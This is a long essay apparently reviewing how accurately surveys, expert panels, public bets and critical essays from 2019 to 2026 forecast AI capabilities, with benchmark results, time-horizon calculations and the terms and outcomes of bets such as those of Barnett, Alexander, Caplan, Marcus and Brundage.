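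On Cybench, some respondents argued that the tasks looked hard but did not work out what the recent trend implied. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, which might suggest that their models could carry out real attacks. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected companies to compete hard for the top score and scores to approach the maximum quickly, as they had on other benchmarks. Epoch AI finds those arguments sound and the result slightly puzzling, because 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one of the models it has tested.

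Respondents judged their uncertainty much better than in 2021. They could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and between 127 and 149 people gave a usable one for each benchmark. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the answer, with a low of 70% for Cybench and a high of 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

#### Who answered, and why it matters

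AI Digest recruited mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, so it reached people who already followed AI news. Of the respondents, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The published researchers in AI Impacts' much larger sample had put the same event at 2047. Three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

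Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how AI researchers in general would have done. The respondents who expected such machines soonest were not the most accurate, so a tendency to expect fast progress probably doesn't explain the results. Those who expected them after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, though the difference could easily be chance. Perhaps the respondents did well simply because they knew the recent scores and how quickly models had neared the maximum on earlier benchmarks, but the survey can't confirm this because it had no comparison group of people who didn't follow the news.

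The largest error was in revenue, which respondents underestimated by nearly half even though they were probably more optimistic about AI than almost any other group. Part of the problem was that the starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, and revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

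The survey also asked about OpenAI's own risk ratings, which ran from "low" to "critical". The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise during 2025, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. The Brier score is

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.26,

slightly worse than the 0.25 a person would get by answering 50% each time. Three questions prove little, but the weapons forecast failed for a specific reason. Respondents doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with only basic training, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have reached that standard.

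### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans monthly rounds through 2028. The panel has over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include professors of computer science and economics, policy researchers and people from industry. When the panel started, 20 of its 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. LEAP's experts are therefore more senior and more varied than AI Digest's readers.

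Most of LEAP's questions are about 2030 or 2040. Two sets of short-range forecasts have already met with evidence.

| Question | Median forecasts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | experts 3.4 hours; superforecasters 3.5; public 3 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Year in which the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | experts 2030; superforecasters 2028; public 2037 | not reached by May 2026 |
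| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | experts 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| The same score by the end of 2030 | experts 33% | 33% soon after the survey closed |

#### The time-horizon forecasts

The survey with the time-horizon questions opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That figure was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and 18 minutes short of the experts'.

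The panel's forecasts were almost exactly what the old trend implied. From 20 April to the end of December is about 8.4 months. With a doubling every seven months, the average pace from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon would grow to

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours.

With the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, the same calculation gives about 7.6 hours. Whether or not the panelists made such a calculation, their numbers fit the trend at a pace that had become out of date.

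METR's November figure of up to 27 hours doesn't settle the LEAP question, because it is a 50% horizon. To find either horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's results, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is the 50% horizon and k is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/k), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when k = 1 and a sixteenth when k = 0.5. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 80% horizon would be nearly seven hours if k = 1 and under two hours if k = 0.5. Converting one measure into the other therefore requires knowing k, the steepness of the curve.

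The 50% and 80% horizons may not be growing at the same rate. METR had found very similar trends for both, but commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about the faster pace of 2026, thought the 80% horizon had begun to lag. Even so, it would be surprising if the LEAP medians turned out right. The superforecasters' figure requires the 80% record to rise by only 13% between May and the end of December, while 50% horizons have been doubling every few months.

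The exact gap between 3.1 and 3.4 hours shouldn't carry much weight. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all biased in the same direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

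Long tasks were also scarce. METR expanded its task set in January 2026, but acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the set still had relatively few tasks that would challenge the newest models. By May, METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

The horizon has another weakness as a measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily for longer ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who knew this in April 2026 could reasonably have expected the doublings to slow down, but they did not.

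Longer time horizons don't mean that models have improved equally at everything. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who underestimated the time horizon could still be right that AI struggles with work where success is hard to check.

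#### The coding forecast

LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems that its organisers keep replacing. In a survey conducted in November and December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% for 2026, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

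A commenter on the Institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. When the Institute asked the question, the four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 added two that no model had solved before. The forecast of 14%, or about two problems, was still too low, but the result looks more dramatic in percentages because each problem is worth almost seven points.

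#### A disputed question about the speed of progress

LEAP's first round described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in weeks. The Institute initially reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

Critics objected in November 2025 that the question was about what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, not about the probability of each scenario. An expert who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and an expert who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

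By early December, the Institute had corrected the passage to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to answer that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. A member of the team defended the question itself, arguing that organisers can check predictions of other people's later answers and so reward accuracy.

The same critics complained that even the "slow" world was ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and respondents had no slower option. The Institute replied that "best match" covers slower worlds too. Some panelists, however, believed that the slow scenario had already arrived. Because respondents disagreed so much about the present, this question probably measures how they read the descriptions as much as what they expect. The time-horizon question can be checked against METR's published results.

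Good Judgment, the company that organises the work of many superforecasters, made a similar complaint about a later round. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it objected that the Institute's blog post made superforecasters sound more "bullish" about AI's own forecasting than the full report did.

### Better forecasts in 2025, worse ones in 2026

Forecasters anticipated a larger share of the actual gains in 2025 than in 2022. In Steinhardt's first contest, the median forecast anticipated 13% of the 2022 gain on MATH and a little over half of the gain on MMLU. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, it anticipated 57% of the gain on Cybench, 74% on OSWorld and around 95% on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, while respondents expected a larger gain on SWE-bench Verified than occurred. The average error fell only modestly, from 13.5 points over four benchmarks in the contest to 10.1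 points over the four in the survey that use percentages, but this is a less fair comparison because scores moved more in 2025.

Forecasts improved partly because forecasters had more evidence. In August 2021 MATH was a few months old, and researchers had tried only a handful of models on it. By the end of 2024, scores on many benchmarks had risen from very low to nearly perfect within a few years, and some of AI Digest's respondents explicitly used that pattern. Forecasters had also learned from past underestimates, which Steinhardt listed as a reason to forecast higher in 2022.

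Timing probably mattered even more. Steinhardt's successful forecasts came less than three weeks after Minerva, and many of AI Digest's respondents answered just after o3. In both cases a new method had just produced a large jump, and forecasters only had to judge how far the method would go in the following year, whereas Hypermind's forecasters in 2021 had to anticipate the jump. The same effect appears within a single survey, where forecasts for FrontierMath were far too low before o3 and slightly too high after it.

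If that is right, forecasters did well in 2025 partly because of when AI Digest asked them, and they should do badly again whenever progress speeds up after they answer. The LEAP results fit this. GPT-5.2 exceeded the coding forecast almost immediately, and within three weeks of the survey opening, Mythos had produced most of the increase in the 80% horizon that the experts expected by the end of the year.

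LEAP's experts are different people from AI Digest's readers, which may explain some of the decline but can't explain all of it. Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. By March, Cotra was already calling that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The November figure of 27 hours, however, is only slightly higher and well within the range Cotra had given. All of this evidence comes from software tasks, so it shows that the improvement of 2025 didn't last in the area where AI was advancing fastest, but not how forecasters did elsewhere in 2026.

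In spring 2026, LEAP's panelists again rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on a ten-point scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. An 8 on the scale means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The experts' shorter-range forecasts still imply a sharp slowdown. The 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, and reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 doublings. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, that would happen in early 2027, three years before the date the median expert gave.

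## Public bets between named people

Panels publish medians, so a wrong forecast usually has little effect on any one member. In a public bet, two named people agree in advance on what would count as being right and usually choose a judge, and the loser pays.

The terms of a bet can be harder to agree on than the stake. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet against the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho on whether AI would soon bring explosive growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15% above its earlier peak within a year. This must happen by the end of 2033. Because growth is measured from the peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Another clause counts only humans as people, in case official statistics ever include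 AI systems in the population. Although the bet is about AI, its terms don't require AI to cause the growth.

### From odds to probabilities

A bettor who stakes S to win W breaks even on average when the expected gain equals the expected loss. If p is the chance of winning,

pW = (1 − p)S, so p = S / (S + W).

MacAskill's side staked $60,000 to win $240,000, so it breaks even if the chance of such growth is 60/300, or 20%. If both sides are betting to make money, MacAskill's side must think the chance is higher than that and Moll's side must think it is lower, though the odds don't show by how much.

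Lopsided odds can say a lot about one bettor and almost nothing about the other. On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage therefore breaks even at

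20,000 / 22,000 ≈ 91%.

Marcus needs only a 9% chance of winning to make the bet worthwhile, so the odds are consistent with his being almost certain that he will win. Marcus and Brundage later added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

Brundage and Marcus also pledged to donate their own amounts whoever wins, so the loser mainly gives up the choice of charity. The 91% therefore strictly applies only if Brundage considers money sent to Marcus's charity wasted.

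### The 2022 offer to people who expected AGI soon

In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this strongly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these seven events would happen:

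- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH without a calculator.
- AI solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first attempt.
- AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A lab uses 10³⁰ operations, or hardware worth $1 billion, to train one model.
- A robot reliably washes and puts away dishes at about human speed.
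- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Takers could bet at even odds with a deadline of the start of 2026, or stake three dollars to win one with a deadline of the start of 2030. To break even, they would need a 50% chance of winning the first bet or a 75% chance of winning the second. Critics objected that someone who gave short timelines a 30% chance had no reason to accept either bet. Barnett replied that the seven events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who took the post seriously should consider them much more likely than 30%. His reply was reasonable, but the odds still didn't test the claim he was disputing.

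Two people accepted the bet. A reader wanted it voided if the major labs deliberately slowed down. When OpenAI revealed that it had spent months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, commenters wondered whether that would count as a deliberate slowdown.

After Minerva's result on MATH in mid-2022, Barnett downloaded the problems for the first time and found that many needed only routine calculation. He also realised that the earlier record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a model by then three years old. He cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, and conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023.

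The concession was early but sound. If o1's score on MATH and the gold-level Olympiad results of 2025 meet the bet's detailed rules, two of the seven events happened before 2026, which is enough for the takers to win even the shorter version of the bet.

In a retrospective, Barnett reviewed each event and was shocked by how poor his reasoning had been on nearly all of them. The $1 billion training run, for instance, required only that the existing trend in computing power continue. He still thought he had been right about the dishes. His expected date for AI to transform the human condition moved from about 2070 to 2047, so he still did not hold the view he had bet against. Besiroglu later took the optimistic side of a bet on mathematical research against the mathematician Daniel Litt, who now expects to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

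### Alexander's five pictures

In 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often drew the right objects but combined them wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander expected such problems to disappear with "a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor replied that solving them would take a real internal model of the world.

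In June 2022 Scott Alexander and Vitor bet $100 on five image prompts, including a llama with a bell on its tail and a raven with a key in its mouth. The terms were that the best model available on 1 June 2025 would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern agreed to judge any dispute.

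The ten attempts made the test much easier, because a model that gets a prompt right only one time in ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one correct picture.

That September, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen would not generate pictures of people, so he had substituted robots, and he counted one robot as a farmer partly because it wore a hat. Readers objected. The data-labelling company Surge AI had its staff check the pictures, and the staff accepted only the cat in a top hat. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

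| Check | Model | Prompts passed | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander; Gwern agreed he had won |

Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o got all five right on the first try. But his original guess of a few months was badly wrong. Even on his own grading of Imagen 3, a model he had not tested himself, the improvement took about two and a half years. He still won because the bet had a three-year deadline.

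In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered composition. The prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a picture of five characters in a line, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed all four times. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

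Alexander had also found a failure, on a crowded picture of a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven. He attributes it to a limit on how much a model can keep track of at once, and expects better models to raise that limit, while Marcus sees it as evidence that the models lack a general ability. The bet could not distinguish between these explanations, because a model could succeed on five short prompts under either one.

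Later models can draw more complicated scenes. In April 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle, with a police car in pursuit. But this is one selected picture, and Marcus's prediction is about how easily someone looking for failures can find them.

### Caplan's economics exams

By January 2023 Barnett was betting on faster progress. His opponent, the economist Bryan Caplan, had won 23 out of 23 bets. ChatGPT had just got a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm, and in *AI Bet!* he argued that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise.

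Barnett and Caplan put up $500 each, and Barnett paid his share at the start. By 30 January 2029, an AI of Barnett's choice will take Caplan's six most recent midterms once each. Barnett wins if it gets an A on at least five. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can throw out an unfair exam.

Two months later GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73 out of 100, enough for an A, which required 60, and would have ranked fourth in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that "Base rates have clearly failed me". He had expected a C in 2023, a B in 2026 and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029.

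That expectation explains why Caplan had liked the bet. If each of six exams has an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As is (6 + 1)/64, or 11%. At even stakes, he needed only a 50% chance of winning to break even, and his own forecast implied an 89% chance.

Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his blog post about the exam, although friends assured him it had not. A later exam, from autumn 2023, made that explanation less likely. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, and 50 points earned an A, according to *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

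Caplan did not concede. In 2023 he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and noted that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. Barnett's own grading also gave GPT-4 an A on the first exam, but he wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he was not yet sure of winning, because the margin was modest and getting As on five exams out of six is harder than getting one. Models have improved greatly since then, so Caplan will very probably lose.

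### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

The bet between Marcus and Brundage is much harder to judge. A panel chosen by both men will have wide discretion to decide whether AI could do each task at modest cost. The suggested limit is $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Ten entirely separate systems would not count, although some tailoring is allowed.

No panel has ruled yet, so the verdicts below are a reading of the public evidence.

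| Task | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventing anything | unclear |
| 2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | probably met |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | unclear |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | not met |
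| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | unclear |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language | contested |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | not met |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | not met |
| 9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | contested |
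| 10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | contested, perhaps met |

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged at the end of 2025 that AI could perhaps pass the reading task, but not any four of the ten tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then. It is still unclear whether they can handle films, obituaries and legal briefs reliably enough to pass, since a system that writes nine good briefs and invents a case in the tenth has not clearly done the task.

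The shortfall is best documented in video games. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours in June 2026. But FireRed is old and famous, and the task covers almost any new game. In the card game Slay the Spire, another set of AI agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a new test based on a complex board game, and its first results suggest that models struggle to learn from experience.

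Clark (2026) ran a headline in *Import AI 466* that AIs "complete week-long programming tasks". METR's 27-hour horizon points the same way, but it is the task length at which AIs succeed half the time, and Marcus and Brundage wrote "reliably" into their bet. AIs are weaker at literary writing. In August 2026, *Planned Obsolescence* still called AI agents' writing poor and judged them clearly unable to produce a first-rate text adventure game from a one-paragraph prompt.

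Whether AI has completed the discovery task depends on what the judges accept as science and as independence. In February 2026 AI models solved over half of ten research-level mathematics questions, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In July Levent Alpöge used an AI model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. But the mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem, and he told Fortune (2026) that such results give the "how" without the "why". Early that summer, mathematicians were saying that AI could carry out research but not decide its direction, according to *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026). The claim that AI's results in mathematics are unimportant is no longer a good reason to mark this task as failed, but a judge could still hold that mathematics is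 not science, or that people chose the problems.

Marcus and Brundage softened the original wording of the proof task after Litt raised concerns. A system must now convert the proofs in 20 papers from different fields into a form that a computer can check, and it must get all 20 right. It may use only theorems that existing computer libraries contain or could easily be extended to include. By August 2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked results, so they can clearly write formal mathematics. But a system that succeeds on 95% of papers has only about a 36% chance of getting all 20 right.

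Brundage can still win if AI fails two of the ten tasks. If it fails at the books and screenplays, it must manage all the other eight, including the video games and the discoveries. If the tasks were independent and equally likely, each would need a chance of about 89% to give Brundage the 91% he needs. This is only a rough guide, because success on one task makes success on others more likely, but 89% was a bold figure for a Pulitzer-calibre book within three years. In a snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

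### Optimists who were wrong without paying

No prominent optimist has yet lost one of these bets and paid, though Brundage may become the first. The optimists' clearest errors so far have been in forecasts, offers to bet, and claims they declined to bet on.

Alexander's premature claim of victory is one example, and many forecasters shared his confidence. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, by the end of 2023. Chen found DALL-E 3 one prompt short, so their Brier score on that question was 0.81. Another market had stood at 62%. Some of its users were furious, and one called Chen an "asshole".

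When Surge AI published the January 2024 check, the llama still had no bell on its tail. The forecasters had come close to winning but had little reason to complain. Surge AI remained confident that the bet on AI would succeed by 2025.

In 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet far more, up to $100,000, that a project called HOC would have AGI by the end of 2025. Taelin defined AGI as an algorithm that could match Taelin at proving theorems in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step. No one took the offer, and Taylor marked the prediction false. In 2025 Taelin predicted that AGI would more likely than not arrive in 2026.

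Elon Musk has been offered the largest bets. When he suggested in 2022 that AGI might arrive by 2029, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) publicly challenged him in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered another bet, and according to his *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising it to $10 million. Musk had still not accepted when Marcus returned to the subject in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*.

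Taylor graded a similar 2024 prediction by Musk "mostly false", but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. If the bet had been made, Musk would probably have lost the $10 million on ordinary definitions. A count of settled bets would then look much less favourable to optimists, even though nobody's beliefs or forecasting skill would have changed.

### Who bets, and on what

Barnett was surprised that so few people took his offer, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen that it was generous. One commenter wondered whether people who talked about short timelines really believed in them. Two more innocent explanations are that few readers had looked closely at the benchmarks and that a person who expects disaster has little use for winnings that arrive afterwards. Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided the second problem in their bet on the end of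 the world by having Caplan pay first. Yudkowsky owes him money if humanity is still here in 2030.

People who bet tend to choose questions they can settle, which may differ somewhat from what they disagree about. Gary Marcus and Brundage dropped tasks in the physical world, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly to keep hardware out of the bet. In another bet, a forum user named Remmelt wins if the AI market crashes by the end of 2026. One test is whether Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Marcus, 2025), Remmelt admits that the revenue tests capture the underlying view only indirectly. (This is a different Marcus.) Remmelt had asked for long odds and accepted stricter terms in return.

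Bettors can instead keep the broad question and trust someone's judgment to settle it. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays Caplan $1,000, so Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is about 17%. Caplan decides what counts as plausible.

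A stake of $100 or $500 is too small to show how strongly a well-paid person believes something. The loser's main penalty is public embarrassment, which Barnett accepted early and Caplan only in part. Ho's $200,000 stake is much larger, but neither side of the growth bet has put any money aside, so payment in 2034 would depend on the loser keeping a promise.

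## Essays and blog posts of 2019 to 2022 on what language models would and would not do

Unlike a bettor, an essayist has no opponent who insists on clear terms. The best-known essays of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 years often mix claims that need to be scored in quite different ways, sometimes in a single paragraph.

In a 2022 exchange, *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples*, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except as a demonstration. He doubted that larger models would avoid GPT-3's blunders, and added that even if they did, that would not show they were approaching AGI.

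The remark about email and briefs describes a failure of a model available at the time. A later model's success can make the remark outdated, but doesn't make it false. The doubt about larger models is a prediction, so it could turn out to be wrong. The remark about AGI is about what success would mean, like the more common claim that a model which answers correctly still doesn't understand. Test scores can't settle such a claim, because the person making it has already denied that the scores matter.

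The remark about legal briefs went out of date within a year. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

### Marcus's questions for GPT-2

Gary Marcus tested GPT-2 by typing the start of a simple story and letting the model continue it. He reported the results in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, January 2020). For a story in which two trophies were on a table and another was added, GPT-2 gave a total of five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. From the premises that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, it concluded that A is bigger than B, which only repeats the first premise. It got about 20.6% right on a small benchmark that Marcus created.

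Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told The New Yorker that perfect prediction of the next word would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus replied that "prediction does not equal understanding". He argued that a person who hears a story about trophies keeps track of where the trophies are, whereas GPT-2 only predicts that a number probably comes next.

He was right about GPT-2, but he didn't say until what date or up to what model size the failures would continue. He wrote that the approach had failed "so far". But he also took the results as a sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches, which would be odd advice unless he expected larger models to keep failing.

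OpenAI announced GPT-3 four months later. The LessWrong post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* (2020) describes a retest in which the model "handled all of them well". The tester changed Marcus's questions slightly, telling GPT-3 that it was the physicist Stephen Hawking and asking about two plates of cookies instead of four.

That makes the retest a little easier than the original, and a favorable prompt can help a lot. But unlike in most later retests, the model could not have learned the answers from Marcus's essay, because the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-3 dated from 2019 or earlier.

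### The GPT-3 tests and two biased samples

In August 2020 Marcus tried again with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. OpenAI would not give them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. They published six failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained trousers go to court in a bathing suit.

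This time they came much closer to a prediction, writing that more data makes for more fluent language but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence". They also anticipated the argument that a better prompt would fix the errors, and showed that GPT-3 did call the juice safe when they turned the story into a multiple-choice question. But they objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will work.

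Marcus and Davis (2020) deserve credit for publishing everything they had tried. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists 157 tests, most of them run at two settings for how randomly the model picks its words. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called those totals "essentially meaningless". Before the tests, they had tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that got a sensible answer.

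The totals are useless as a grade for GPT-3 because Marcus and Davis had kept only prompts that one version of the model got wrong. On a fresh attempt, GPT-3 got 45% of the tests right, so its answers evidently depended a great deal on settings and luck.

In June 2022, Scott Alexander published *My Bet*, which included his wager on image prompts. In it he described a cycle in which Gary Marcus lists failures, a larger model fixes them, and critics find slightly harder ones. He tested the version of GPT-3 then available on six failures Marcus had published. It got four right and one wrong, and its other answer was questionable.

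Davis and Marcus (2022) objected in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but never deterioration. The objection is sound. If the model had not changed since 2020 and had a 45% chance of getting each of the six prompts right, it would still get four or more right about one time in four.

So Davis and Marcus reran the whole collection, now 80 examples at one setting.

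| | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| June 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

A gain of five points on samples this small could easily be chance. Some answers got worse. On a question about six frogs on a log, where two leave and three join, the 2020 model gave the correct answer, seven, while the 2022 model gave five.

The grading was strict, though. When a diner had no spoon for a bowl of soup, GPT-3 suggested asking the waiter for one, and Davis and Marcus marked the answer as a failure because it went on to suggest a fork. They acknowledged that the newer model went off topic much less and made subtler mistakes, which is progress that a count of passes and failures doesn't show.

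The evidence that larger models had fixed GPT-3's failures was therefore weaker in mid-2022 than Alexander made it sound, but it became much stronger with GPT-4. According to *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a LessWrong post, GPT-4 could get most of a list of 15 GPT-3 failures right. The post puts GPT-4 a year after that list, but the gap from the August 2020 essay was about two and a half years.

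Nobody seems to have published a full rerun by the original graders. Davis's own list, *Reports on Informal Experiments*, runs to July 2025 and has no further round of the commonsense set. His later tests of language models cover mathematics, science, metre and rhyme. He had probably stopped finding questions like the one about frogs on a log informative by the time he moved to undergraduate mathematics. In October 2024 he found OpenAI's o1-preview "very much stronger" on a set of mathematics and science problems than GPT-4 with its calculation tools had been 14 months earlier, according to a passage that a reader quoted on Marcus's newsletter.

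In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus conceded that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But in a passage that Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. He meant the lack of a world model, an internal picture of objects and events that the system updates as a story unfolds.

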